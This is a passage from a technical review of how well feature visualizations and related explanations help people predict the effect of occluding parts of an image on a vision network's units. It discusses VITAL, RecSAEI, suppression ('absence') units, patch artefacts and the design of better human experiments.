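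Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, went further towards realistic images. Their method adjusts an image until the activations inside the network have roughly the same distribution as they do for a set of real pictures, rather than maximizing the activation. The real pictures are 50 random photographs from the category for an output unit, and the cropped pieces of photographs that matter most to the unit for a hidden unit.

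This makes the images easier to recognize, but it weakens the argument that they show only causes. If birds in the reference photographs usually stand on grass, an image that matches the photographs will tend to contain grass too. Görgün and colleagues discuss this problem and, for hidden units, weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, which should remove most of the grass. They generally leave the weighting out for output units, noting that it would make the images more faithful to the network's reasoning but harder for people to read. With the weighting, the image for a type of mushroom shows little besides the cap.

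In their first study, 58 volunteers rated how well a visualization fitted a given word, rated how well it fitted the photographs that activate a hidden unit, and described visualizations in their own words. None of these tasks involved predicting anything about a unit's activation. VITAL did best in all three. In the last task, a program compared each description with the true category name, and the median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. These results show that people recognize what is in the images, but they are little evidence of whether that content drives the unit.

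A second study, with 42 participants, is closer to the occlusion experiments. Görgün and colleagues say they followed the protocol of the MACO study and the 2021 experiment, using four output units and nine hidden units from ResNet50. They compared VITAL with MACO, the 2017 method and DeepInversion. DeepInversion is an older technique that also uses statistics of real images, but it works only for output units.

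| Method | Output units | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| 2017 method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The participants probably judged occluded images, but this is not entirely clear. According to the study's welcome page, the study was about predicting how changes such as occlusions affect parts of a network. However, the main text calls it a "simple option-based evaluation" similar to the part of the first study in which people compared visualizations with strongly activating photographs. The written description also gives no patch size or rule for placing patches, so the participants may have only matched images, without any occlusion.

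Either way, the scores are hard to interpret, because Görgün and colleagues report no group without references. Participants scored between 87% and 100% with every method. If the queries were occluded as in 2021, the MACO pilot suggests that people might have scored above 80% on the output units without any explanation. If the study was a matching task, participants could have succeeded by noticing almost any similarity.

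The differences are also small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with each participant giving one answer per method for output units and three for hidden units, or 42 and 126 answers per method in total. If so, VITAL's lead over MACO is three answers for output units and eight for hidden units. The hidden-unit lead is close to significant on a simple test, but that test treats all 126 answers as independent, although each person gave three of them.

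MACO leads the 2017 method by only one correct answer in one comparison and two in the other. That is much less than its advantage in the 2023 experiment, but the study cannot contradict the earlier result because nearly everyone answered correctly. It would need far more participants to tell the two methods apart.

### Related experiments since 2024

Apart from VITAL's second study, no preprint from 2024 to 2026 appears to report an experiment in which people chose between occluded copies of a photograph. A few experiments are similar but don't alter the images. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), participants saw six images that strongly activate a unit and had to pick out a new activating image and an inhibiting one. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a study that began with 21 participants. They rated how strongly they expected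 a unit to respond to each of 16 regions in ten images, choosing low, medium or high. The study covered only two units, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water, but took participants 25 minutes on average.

Colin, Goetschalckx, Serre and Oliver ran the largest of these experiments for *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. The first three had also worked on the MACO study. Participants saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps marking where the unit responds in each. They then saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the unit would respond.

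This task resembles occlusion prediction because the correct answer is another heatmap, which a program makes by hiding random parts of the photograph many times and recording the effect on the unit's activation. Someone who can point to the hottest spot can therefore also say roughly where a patch would lower the activation most. The task also avoids the problem of placing a second patch, since participants choose from the whole photograph instead of from two options.

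Scores run from 0 to 100, and a click on a spot of average heat scores 50. The medians for the six networks ranged from 71 to 86, so people clearly had some idea of where to click. The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the MACO image, because everyone saw all three kinds of explanation together. It also had no group without explanations, and a person who always clicked on the main object would probably score well above 50.

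## Explanations that show what lowers a unit's activation

MACO, VITAL and the 2017 method produce images meant to show what activates a unit most strongly, but in the occlusion-prediction task people have to predict how the activation falls from that peak. Reference images that show low activation might help, as weakly activating images tended to help in the matching task.

A unit's activation can be low because the image lacks what activates the unit, or because it contains something that suppresses the unit. Covering part of a photograph can lower the activation by hiding what activates the unit, or raise it by hiding what suppresses the unit. Two papers from 2026 propose explanations that show more than what activates a unit most. One edits photographs to lower or raise a chosen activation, and the other looks for things that suppress a unit.

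### Turning one feature down in a photograph

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) explain the features of sparse autoencoders in *From Activation to Intervention*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a feature and has an activation for each image, so a feature can take the place of a unit in experiments like the ones above.

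The researchers used two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which in this study split an image into 256 tiles and represent each tile with 1,024 numbers. The dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 32 are active on a typical tile. Two features can be active in the same places in nearly the same photographs, even though one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. People cannot tell such features apart by looking at strongly activating images.

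The researchers' method, RecSAEI, changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. Let $h_p$ be the list of numbers for tile $p$, $z_{p,k}$ the activation of feature $k$ on that tile, and $w_k$ the feature's pattern. The method multiplies $z_{p,k}$ by a scale $\gamma$. The autoencoder could then rebuild the tile from the edited activations, but it rebuilds imperfectly, so the result would contain errors that have nothing to do with feature $k$. RecSAEI instead keeps the original numbers and adds only the difference between the edited and unedited rebuilds, in which everything except feature $k$ cancels out:

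$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, and setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature. If the feature's activation on a tile is 2, then $\gamma = 0$ subtracts $2w_k$ and $\gamma = 4$ adds $6w_k$.

The method edits only the tiles where the feature is most active, enough to cover 80% of its total activation. The edited tiles then pass through the rest of the network and into a decoder, a second network that turns the first network's output back into an image. The viewer sees one version of the photograph with the feature reduced and one with it increased. For one feature, the strongly activating photographs showed birds with pale tail feathers, so the feature could have concerned the tail's colour, its pose or birds in flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that it concerns colour.

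A picture of the peak doesn't show what lowers a unit's activation. For the two toy units that share a peak, lowering the first unit's activation should make a dog's eyes fade, and lowering the second's should make the muzzle fade.

This works only if the decoder is faithful, but the decoder has learned what photographs look like and may add details that usually accompany a change. Gu and colleagues checked this by running the edited images back through the network and measuring the feature again. Its activation had moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of edits. In the rest, it had moved the wrong way or not at all, so those images did not show what they were supposed to.

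Edits worked better for features that describe the whole image. A transformer can keep a summary of the image separate from the tiles, and the decoder cannot turn that summary into a picture. The researchers therefore calculated which tile features most affected a summary feature and changed those together. This moved the summary feature in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. However, they tested edited images as explanations only for the tile features.

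### A language model as the judge

For this test, the researchers sampled 1,000 features for each combination of network and dataset and chose five pairs of photographs per feature. The network represents the two photographs in a pair as more similar than 99% of random pairs, but one activates the feature less than 15% as much as the other. Instead of human participants, GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, saw an explanation of the feature and had to pick the photograph that activated it more.

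This is a harder version of the matching task, because the two photographs look alike, but neither has a patch on it. These are the accuracies for DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet:

| Explanation | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongly activating and edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
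| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

On NABirds, adding edited images to strongly activating ones raised accuracy by 1.9 points, while adding ordinary photographs with low activations raised it by 6.7. Across all eight combinations of four datasets and two networks, the weakly activating photographs raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Edited images raised it by at most 2.8 points in seven combinations and lowered it by 3.3 points in the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3.

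When the judge already had both strongly and weakly activating photographs, adding edited images raised its accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven combinations and lowered it by 0.7 points in the same exception. Each accuracy was measured on 5,000 pairs and has an error of roughly ±1.3 points, so no single gain is convincing. Together, the gains in seven of the eight combinations are better evidence that edited images help a little.

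The loss on ImageNet is larger than any gain from adding edited images to strongly activating ones. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broader categories already make the choice easier, which would explain a small gain but not a loss.

Accuracy also varied between experiments. In two smaller ones, each with 200 features from DINOv3 on NABirds, the judge scored 70.6% and 63.4% with strongly activating images alone. Adding edited images raised these scores by 1.5 and 2.0 points, so the gain varied less than the accuracy itself.

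In one of these smaller experiments, the language model also summarized each set of images in a sentence and then judged from the sentence alone. It scored 67.3% with sentences based on strongly and weakly activating images, and 67.1% when the sentences also drew on edited images. When it judged from the images directly, adding the edited ones raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. The researchers' explanation is that one sentence can hold only limited information. Another possibility is that the edited images gave the judge more to compare the photographs with, without giving it a clearer idea of the feature.

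People may benefit less than the language model did. They would have to take in several versions of each photograph, and the crowdworkers in 2021 spent only a few seconds on each trial.

### Units that respond to something missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study things that suppress a unit. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation:

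$$a(x \text{ with the concept}) < a(x \text{ without the concept})$$

Such a unit needs a negative weight on a neuron in the layer below that detects the concept. It also needs something that raises its activation, such as a second concept or a constant that the network adds to the unit's input sum, because otherwise it would output zero whether or not the concept was present.

In an invented example, a unit subtracts the evidence $l$ for a Leonberger (another large, long-haired dog) from the evidence $c$ for a Border Collie, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. A photograph shows both dogs on a lawn, with $c = 1$ and $l = 0.6$.

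| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Uncovered photograph | 0.4 |
| Lawn covered | 0.4 |
| Leonberger covered | 1.0 |
| Collie covered | 0 |

Covering the Leonberger raises the activation from 0.4 to 1.0, because the patch hides what was lowering it. The relative activation difference between the last two copies is (1.0 − 0) / 0.4 = 2.5. This value could not exceed 1 if patches only lowered the activation.

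A feature visualization of this unit would show a collie and no trace of a Leonberger, since any trace would lower the activation. Someone who had seen it would still choose correctly between covering the collie and covering the Leonberger. But they would have no reason to prefer covering the Leonberger to covering the lawn, although the activation is 1.0 with the Leonberger covered and 0.4 with the lawn covered.

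This gap probably mattered little in the 2021 occlusion experiment. Zimmermann and colleagues used strongly activating photographs, which are unlikely to contain much that suppresses the unit. One patch also always hid the main cause of the activation, so participants would never have had to compare the Leonberger with the lawn. Suppression should matter more in ordinary photographs, which often contain both things that raise a unit's activation and things that lower it.

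### Evidence from toy networks and ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues started with a small network they built by hand, modelled on motion detection in flies. One of its outputs adds up left-to-right motion and subtracts right-to-left motion. The inputs that activated this output most showed only left-to-right motion, while those that activated it least showed the right-to-left motion that suppresses it.

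They then trained a two-layer network on 20,000 tiny images to detect whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight on one that responds to green. Adding a green pixel lowered the output's average activation from 0.22 to −0.11.

Their main experiment used networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, the researchers took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48×48-pixel crop from another photograph into a random corner. The table gives the average activations, measured before negative values become zero:

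| Crop | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that activates the unit strongly | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| One of the least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Covering a corner of a photograph with one of a unit's least activating crops reduced the unit's activation by about two thirds in VGG19 and four fifths in ResNet-50, compared with covering it with a random crop. A random crop hides the corner too, so the further drop must come from what the least activating crops contain. The reduction was much smaller in the middle of ResNet-50 (from 0.24 to 0.18 in the third of its four blocks). The units in the 2021 experiment came from nine depths of InceptionV1, so suppression may have been weak for many of them.

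The effect was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. In a vision transformer, for which the researchers used a different measure, it was significant for 615 of 768. By the paper's definition, nearly every unit encodes an absence. But under that definition, a concept can be any family of patterns with the same effect on a unit, whether or not a person could name it. Most units have some negative weights, so a search through a large set of crops will nearly always find crops that lower the activation.

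One ResNet-50 unit matters for recognizing Border Collies, and its least activating crops include pictures of Leonbergers. The researchers saw the same pattern in other units, which seem to help separate similar categories by activating less when features of the wrong one are present. However, they picked the three crops in each published example by hand from the eight least activating, and the full sets are more mixed.

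Suppression also affects the network's decisions, though less than one result suggests. When the researchers pasted the eight crops that least activated a photograph's most important unit along the photograph's border, ResNet-50 changed its answer in 84% of the photographs it had classified correctly, compared with 8% for random crops. But pasted crops can also add evidence for another class, as a crop of a Leonberger does for "Leonberger". When the researchers allowed activations to fall but not to rise, the answer changed in 8.2% of photographs with the least activating crops and 3.5% with random crops, which is a fairer estimate of the effect of suppression alone.

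Skin images offer a more practical example in which covering part of an image should raise an activation. In a widely used collection, benign lesions often appear next to coloured patches. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by training a network on images in which every benign lesion had a patch and no malignant one did. The network learned to use the presence or absence of a patch to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Adding a patch to images of malignant lesions lowered the average output for "malignant" from −0.06 to −0.73, so covering the patch should raise that output.

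A standard correction penalizes the network for using the coloured patch as evidence for "benign". After this correction, a network still recognized only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch. Also penalizing the patch's influence on the "malignant" output raised this to 43%. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, as high as for a network trained without the bias.

### Showing people what suppresses a unit

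To show what suppresses a unit, Hesse and colleagues propose running feature visualization in reverse:

$$x_{\min} = \arg\min_x \; a(x)$$

The program has to use the activation from before negative values are set to zero, because otherwise changing the pixels of a strongly suppressed image would not change the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made such images in 2017, and Borowski and colleagues used them as the weakly activating synthetic references in the matching task, but reading them as pictures of what has to be missing for the unit to activate is new.

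Minimized images don't directly show what people need to predict in most occlusion trials. They show what lowers a unit's activation when added to an image, whereas a patch usually lowers it by hiding what activates the unit. For a unit that responds to a dog's eyes, a minimized image might show an unrelated texture, which doesn't help someone predict whether covering the muzzle matters. RecSAEI's edited images are more relevant because they show the feature that activates the unit fading in a real photograph.

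Neither paper tested whether its explanations help people on the occlusion-prediction task. Hesse and colleagues measured only networks, and Gu and colleagues had a language model compare unoccluded photographs. Testing minimized images on people would be fairly easy because Borowski and colleagues already made such images for all 18 units in the 2021 experiment. Testing RecSAEI would take more work because its decoders reconstruct images from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, so InceptionV1 would need its own autoencoder and decoder.

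## What predicting an intervention measures that matching does not

The matching task and the occlusion-prediction task look similar to participants, but occlusion prediction requires more knowledge about the unit. Matching queries can differ in subject, colour and background at the same time, whereas the two copies in an occlusion trial differ only in the areas covered by the patches.

### One imagined unit in both tasks

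Suppose a unit responds to the red comb on a rooster's head. The photographs that activate it most show roosters in farmyards, so a comb, tail feathers and grass appear together in nearly all of them. Let $c$, $f$ and $g$ say how visible each of these is in an image, from 0 to 1. A participant who has studied the references has some idea of how much each one matters to the unit, which weights of zero or more can represent:

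$$h(x) = w_c\,c + w_f\,f + w_g\,g$$

The participant picks the query with the higher $h$. If $x_1$ is the correct query and $x_2$ the wrong one, the answer is right when this difference is positive:

$$h(x_1) - h(x_2) = w_c\,\Delta c + w_f\,\Delta f + w_g\,\Delta g$$

In a matching trial, the correct query might show a rooster in a farmyard and the wrong one a van on a street. All three differences are then 1, and the sum is positive unless all the weights are zero, so even a participant who is sure the unit detects grass gets the trial right.

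When the participant compares two copies of the rooster photograph, one with a patch on the grass and one with a patch on the comb, the feathers are equally visible in both. Then $\Delta c = 1$, $\Delta f = 0$ and $\Delta g = -1$, so the participant is right only if $w_c > w_g$. If the patches hide the tail and the comb instead, the participant is right only if $w_c > w_f$.

| Participant's idea | Rooster or van | Grass covered or comb covered | Tail covered or comb covered |
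|---|---|---|---|
| The comb | Right | Right | Right |
| The whole rooster | Right | Right | Has to guess |
| The tail feathers | Right | Has to guess | Wrong |
| The grass | Right | Wrong | Has to guess |

All four participants get the same score on the matching trial. Their scores differ on the occlusion trials, but each trial compares only the two things that the patches hide. When one patch covers the grass and the other covers the comb, a participant who thinks the unit responds to the whole rooster does as well as one who knows it responds to the comb.

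Occlusion prediction can separate features that usually occur together, but only if each patch covers a different one. The trials in the 2021 experiment were probably closer to the easier kind, with one patch on the background. In the experiment by Fel and colleagues, only the trials with both patches on one object resemble the last column.

Photographs of roosters without combs are hard to find, but it is easy to make one by covering the comb with a patch. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about causal claims in research on language models, describes the same problem for text. Testing whether a model treats the sentiment of a text separately from its topic requires texts in which only one of them changes.

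### A 19-point lead in one task and none in the other

In the online replication of the matching task, participants with photographs scored 19 points higher than participants with feature visualizations. In the occlusion experiment, both groups scored 67%. The rooster suggests a tidy explanation, which is that photographs show what kind of picture a unit likes, which is enough for matching, but leave the cause ambiguous. That may be part of the story, but the two experiments differed in much more than the question they asked:

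| | Online matching replication | Occlusion experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Query images | Two photographs from opposite ends of a ranking | Two copies of one strongly activating photograph |
| Difference in activation | Large in every trial | Large in some trials, small in others |
| Units | 9, all from the 3×3 branch | 9 from the 3×3 branch and 9 from the pooling branch |
| Weakly activating references | Yes | No |
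| Practice | 2 trials | Blocks of 4 until one was perfect |

The smaller activation differences make every kind of reference look less useful, so they could shrink a gap between two kinds. A rough calculation suggests that they don't account for all of the change. It uses the earlier model of participants' errors, in which accuracy is $\Phi(z)$ and a larger $z$ means a clearer signal relative to the participant's error. In the matching replication, $z$ was 0.99 for photographs (84% accuracy) and 0.39 for visualizations (65%), a ratio of about 0.39. In the occlusion experiment, 67% accuracy with photographs corresponds to a $z$ of 0.44. If the ratio had stayed the same, $z$ for visualizations would have been 0.17, and accuracy would have been 57%.

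People scored 60% with no references, so the group with visualizations would more plausibly have guessed and scored about 60% too. Photographs would then have led by about 7 points, but the observed lead was 0 ± 5. Something other than difficulty probably helped to close the gap, though this model is too crude to identify it.

Photographs may have lost an advantage over feature visualizations partly because participants were not shown weakly activating reference images. In the second laboratory experiment of Borowski and colleagues, photographs led by 8 points when participants saw a single strongly activating image and by 19 when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. The advantage from the weakly activating images may have had little to do with understanding what causes a unit to activate.

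The two experiments also differ in some of their units, which could matter because the pooling branch supplied both the hardest unit in the occlusion experiment and one of the easiest. This difference is the simplest to remove, since the nine 3×3 units appear to be the same in both experiments. Zimmermann and colleagues published their data, so anyone could compare the two kinds of reference on those nine units alone. Each condition would have 450 answers, for an error of roughly ±4 points, but the other differences between the experiments would remain.

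### Why the control group matters more

In the matching task, people without references scored close to 50%, because either a rooster or a van could be the right answer for some unit. A score of 82% with visualizations is therefore easy to interpret.

The query photograph in the occlusion task is one of those that activate the unit most, so it gives participants information about the unit. The two copies have different parts covered and together show nearly the whole picture. Participants in the no-reference condition of the 2021 experiment therefore saw one natural exemplar of the unit in every trial, and a single natural exemplar was enough for 73% accuracy in the matching task.

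The control group saw no reference images, but the query photograph was itself an example of what the machine favored. The group's 60% accuracy reflects that one example plus whatever people assume about pictures in general, and guessing rules that use only the query image reach about the same accuracy. The gain from references is therefore the value of nine more images, rather than the value of having an explanation at all. Participants may not have realized that the photograph was an example, in which case they used less of this information than they could have.

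Raw accuracy in this task means little on its own. The control group in the pilot by Fel and colleagues scored 83%, so a method that produced the same score there would have taught people nothing. In the 2021 experiment, that score would have been far better than anything participants achieved. Comparing two experiments therefore requires comparing each group's gain over its own control group.

### Which causal question the task asks

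Joshi and colleagues sort questions about networks with a scheme by Judea Pearl, whose work also supplied the principle behind the occlusion task. The scheme has three levels, and evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher one:

| Level | Question about the rooster unit |
|---|---|
| Association | Do photographs with combs tend to activate the unit more? |
| Intervention | Does hiding the comb change the unit's activation? |
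| Counterfactual | This photograph gave an activation of 6.0. Would it still have done so without the comb? |

A participant can solve the matching task with associations alone, because combs, feathers and grass all occur with high activations. Giving the network a different photograph is technically an intervention too, since the experimenter sets every pixel. But the claim about feature visualizations concerns features within the picture, and two natural photographs differ in many of those at once. The patch changes a few and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

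The occlusion task is therefore at least interventional. Its wording makes it sound counterfactual, since each trial concerns one particular photograph and what would happen to it. Pearl's recipe for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. Infer from what actually happened any hidden factors that contributed to it.
2. Change the one thing the question is about.
3. Work out the result with the hidden factors held fixed.

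The first step is unnecessary for the unit's activation because the pixels fix the activation completely, with no hidden factors. The counterfactual answer for a patch at position $p$ is therefore $a(x_p)$, the activation the program computes by running the covered copy through the network. This is also the interventional answer, so the task needs only the first kind of evidence.

Participants predict the results of two interventions on a photograph and compare them. They aren't given the photograph's activation and asked what would have to change to lower it, as they would be in the counterfactual simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. Zimmermann and colleagues call the task "counterfactual-inspired", which is about right, since the question is interventional but concerns a particular photograph.

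A truly counterfactual question would be about the scene, such as what the unit's activation would have been if this rooster had hatched without a comb. Answering it requires inferring the light, pose and background from the photograph, removing the comb, and rendering the bare head. Covering the head with a flat square is a different change and may affect the activation differently.

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which quantity their evidence estimates. When they had language models annotate 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of networks, roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The occlusion experiment estimates

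$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}_{u,x}\left[\,P(\text{right} \mid \text{references}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{no references})\,\right]$$

where $u$ ranges over 18 channels and $x$ over their most strongly activating photographs, for one kind of patch at two positions that a program chose. Calling this "causal understanding" assumes that the gain would be similar for other photographs, other patches and other ways of asking, and most objections to the task dispute one of those assumptions.

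### What a patch adds to the picture

Covering part of an image is an old way to study a network. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and measured how the activations changed, and Zhou and colleagues later filled the square with random pixels. The effect of the patch is a subtraction:

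$$\phi_p = a(x) - a(x_p)$$

A patch removes what it hides, but it also adds a flat square with straight edges. If the unit responds to the square, $\phi_p$ mixes the two effects.

Suppose a unit in an early module responds to horizontal edges. A patch on a cloudy sky adds two, its top and bottom, so the activation may be higher than in the uncovered photograph. Because the program looks for the position with the highest activation, it would choose such a spot. The correct answer would then depend on the patch's border, and a participant who considered only which edges in the photograph the patch hid could be wrong despite knowing what the unit detects.

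More generally, a network's behaviour on unnatural images may be close to arbitrary, because training shapes a network only where there is data. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) illustrates this with a classifier that separates points with two features into two groups. Setting one feature to zero moves some points into a region without training data, where the boundary between the groups depends on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. The classifier gets these points wrong, and a researcher wrongly concludes that the feature was essential. Filling part of an image with its average colour or a blur can have the same effect.

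Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by comparing the network's five most likely categories for each photograph before and after covering part of it with a patch. They found an overlap for 97.8% of the images and concluded that the patches have only a marginal effect on the network's overall activity and predictions.

The figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The paper reports only how often the top five predictions overlapped, and on the plainest reading, one shared category out of five is enough. A network could then go from being 95% sure of "cock" to ranking it fifth, behind four kinds of furniture, and still meet the criterion. The criterion does rule out completely random predictions, since two random sets of five out of 1,000 categories would share a member only about 2.5% of the time.

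The check also measures the wrong quantity, the network's final prediction. That prediction combines evidence from thousands of units, so it can stay the same while one unit in an early module behaves strangely. And a stable prediction does not mean the image is natural, because a network may well recognize a rooster with a brown square on its tail. The check shows that the patches rarely disrupt the network's prediction, but it does not show whether the change in the unit that the participant has to judge comes from the missing content or from the square.

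A better defence is that both copies contain a patch of the same size, so any effect of the patch itself should partly cancel out when participants compare them. It won't cancel fully, because each patch has the average colour of what it hides and stands out much more on a detailed head than on plain grass. Fong and Vedaldi warn in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) that constant colours create artefacts through sharp contrasts more easily than blur does.

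Researchers have proposed two remedies. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the patch but adjusts its measured effect by a score for how normal the covered image looks. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how Zintgraf and colleagues instead replace the hidden pixels with what would plausibly be there given the rest of the picture, averaged over the possibilities. This requires a model of what pictures look like.

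Filling the occluded area with plausible content would undermine the occlusion test in a different way. The most plausible thing on top of a rooster's neck is a head with a comb, so the model that fills the gap would put back the feature that the experimenter wanted to remove, and the activation would barely fall. A square looks unnatural but removes the comb, whereas a plausible fill would keep features together in the test images that occur together in natural ones.

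### The size and shape of the patch

A 90-pixel square often hides the part of the image that causes a unit's activation along with the parts next to it, a limitation that Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. But a large patch also changes the activation more, which gives participants a clearer question.

The position of the square matters as well as its size. Even a 90-pixel square can separate a comb from a beak if its lower edge runs between them, so that it hides the comb and the sky above. But the program searched for the position that gave the lowest activation, and if the unit responds only to the comb, a patch that also hides the beak lowers the activation just as much. So it was a matter of chance whether the patches distinguished between neighbouring features.

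Another limit remains however small the patch is. Suppose that a unit responds to red flesh on a rooster's head, and either the comb or the wattles (the flaps under the beak) are enough to activate it fully:

$$a = \max(\text{comb}, \text{wattles})$$

When an image shows both the comb and the wattles, covering either one leaves the activation at 1 because the other is still visible. Covering both brings it to 0. Covering only one part at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither matters.

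*Local Additive Feature Attribution* expresses this with the Shapley value, which divides a total among contributors by averaging what each adds over every possible joining order. The comb adds 1 if it joins before the wattles and 0 if it joins after them, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Occlusion measures only what the covered part adds when it joins last, which is 0 here. Occlusion's result is biased whenever the covered and uncovered parts depend on each other.

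Such a unit would produce trials in which the copies barely differ, or differ because of something minor. Participants could understand the unit perfectly and still score close to 50%.

### Strong photographs, two options and an averaged activation

The experiment used only photographs that activate a unit extremely strongly. This makes practical sense, because covering parts of a photograph that barely activates the unit produces two copies with activations near zero, leaving nothing to predict. But understanding a unit should include knowing how it responds to ordinary pictures. Borowski and colleagues mention a related criticism of feature visualizations, that they may miss features which only ever bring a unit to, say, 70% of its maximum. The query photographs have the same limitation, so omitting such a feature from a visualization would not hurt participants' performance in this test.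 The test also could not show much about the units that Hesse and colleagues describe, whose activation depends on something being absent.

Choosing between two copies is also easier than making a prediction from scratch. Zimmermann and colleagues say they offered two ready-made options so they could run the experiment on a large scale. However, participants only have to recognize the more important of two regions, not find it themselves. They also never say how much the activation would fall, so someone who expects a drop of 5% gets the same credit as someone who correctly expects 80%. And because a guess is right half the time, each answer carries little information, which is one reason the errors on the published averages are so large.

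Finally, the activation is an average over a whole channel. Suppose that the channel is a grid of 14×14 neurons. Four of them respond to the rooster's comb with an activation of 20 each, and 160 respond faintly to the reddish soil with 0.5 each, so comb and soil each contribute 80 to the sum. One patch can hide the whole comb and remove half of the activation. The same patch on the soil would cover the area of about 31 neurons and remove about 10%. The program would therefore place its patch on the comb, and participants who think of the channel as a comb detector would do well, although the comb accounts for only half of its activation.

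Using the average in the questions is consistent with the feature visualizations, which maximize the same average. Testing a single neuron would have required different visualizations. But an optimizer can raise an average by repeating a pattern all over the image, so the visualization may give little idea of how much of the pattern a photograph needs or where it has to be.

Despite these objections, the occlusion task tests the claim about causes at least as well as matching does. The matching experiments also use extreme photographs, two options and averaged activation, so only the problems with the patch are specific to the occlusion task. Those problems come from altering the image, which is also what makes the task informative.

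### What a better test would vary

The most useful change would be to choose patches that distinguish between competing ideas about what a unit responds to. Before the experiment, one group of people could look at the unit's photographs and write down what they think it responds to. For the rooster unit, common answers might be "comb", "head" and "feathers". The experimenters would then place one patch over the comb alone and the other over the tail, so that people with different ideas give different answers. If visualizations remove ambiguity that photographs leave, they should help on these trials. Adding more ordinary trials would be a poor substitute.

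The patches could also differ in size and shape. Fong and Vedaldi had a program learn the shape of the covered region on a coarse 28×28 grid, which it enlarged eightfold to keep the outline smooth. In an experiment with people, a tailored outline would reveal what the network relied on, because viewers would recognize a hole in the shape of a comb. Plain squares of several sizes would be safer, and any other shape would need its own control group.

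Filling the patches in several ways would be a better check than counting shared predictions. For each pair of copies, the program could use the average colour, a blur and random pixels, and keep the pair only if the same copy has the higher activation every time. Checking the 180 photographs in the 2021 experiment would mean running only 720 more images through the network, since the average-colour copies already exist. In the remaining trials, the answer would probably depend on what the patch hides.

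Experiments could use photographs that activate the unit less strongly to test whether people can predict anything besides the loss of a very strong response. Some could produce half or a quarter of the unit's highest activation, and others could be ones where covering a part raises the activation. Participants could place the patch themselves, or use a slider to estimate how much of the activation would remain. The slider estimates would show whether people understand the size of an effect and not only which of two effects is larger.

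An experiment to find out why photographs lost their lead would run both tasks with the same units and the same numbers of strongly and weakly activating references. Three reference conditions (visualizations, photographs and none) and two tasks make six groups. With fifty people per group, the difference between the leads in the two tasks would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The experiment would then easily detect a drop from 19 points to zero, and would detect a drop of 10 points about 80% of the time.

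The control groups' answers also show which trials people can solve without an explanation, so the experimenters could set those trials aside and compare the other groups on the rest. They would have to select the trials with one set of control participants and measure the baseline with another. Otherwise, some trials would count as difficult only because a few people guessed badly by chance, and the references would seem to help on those trials even if the next group only had average luck.
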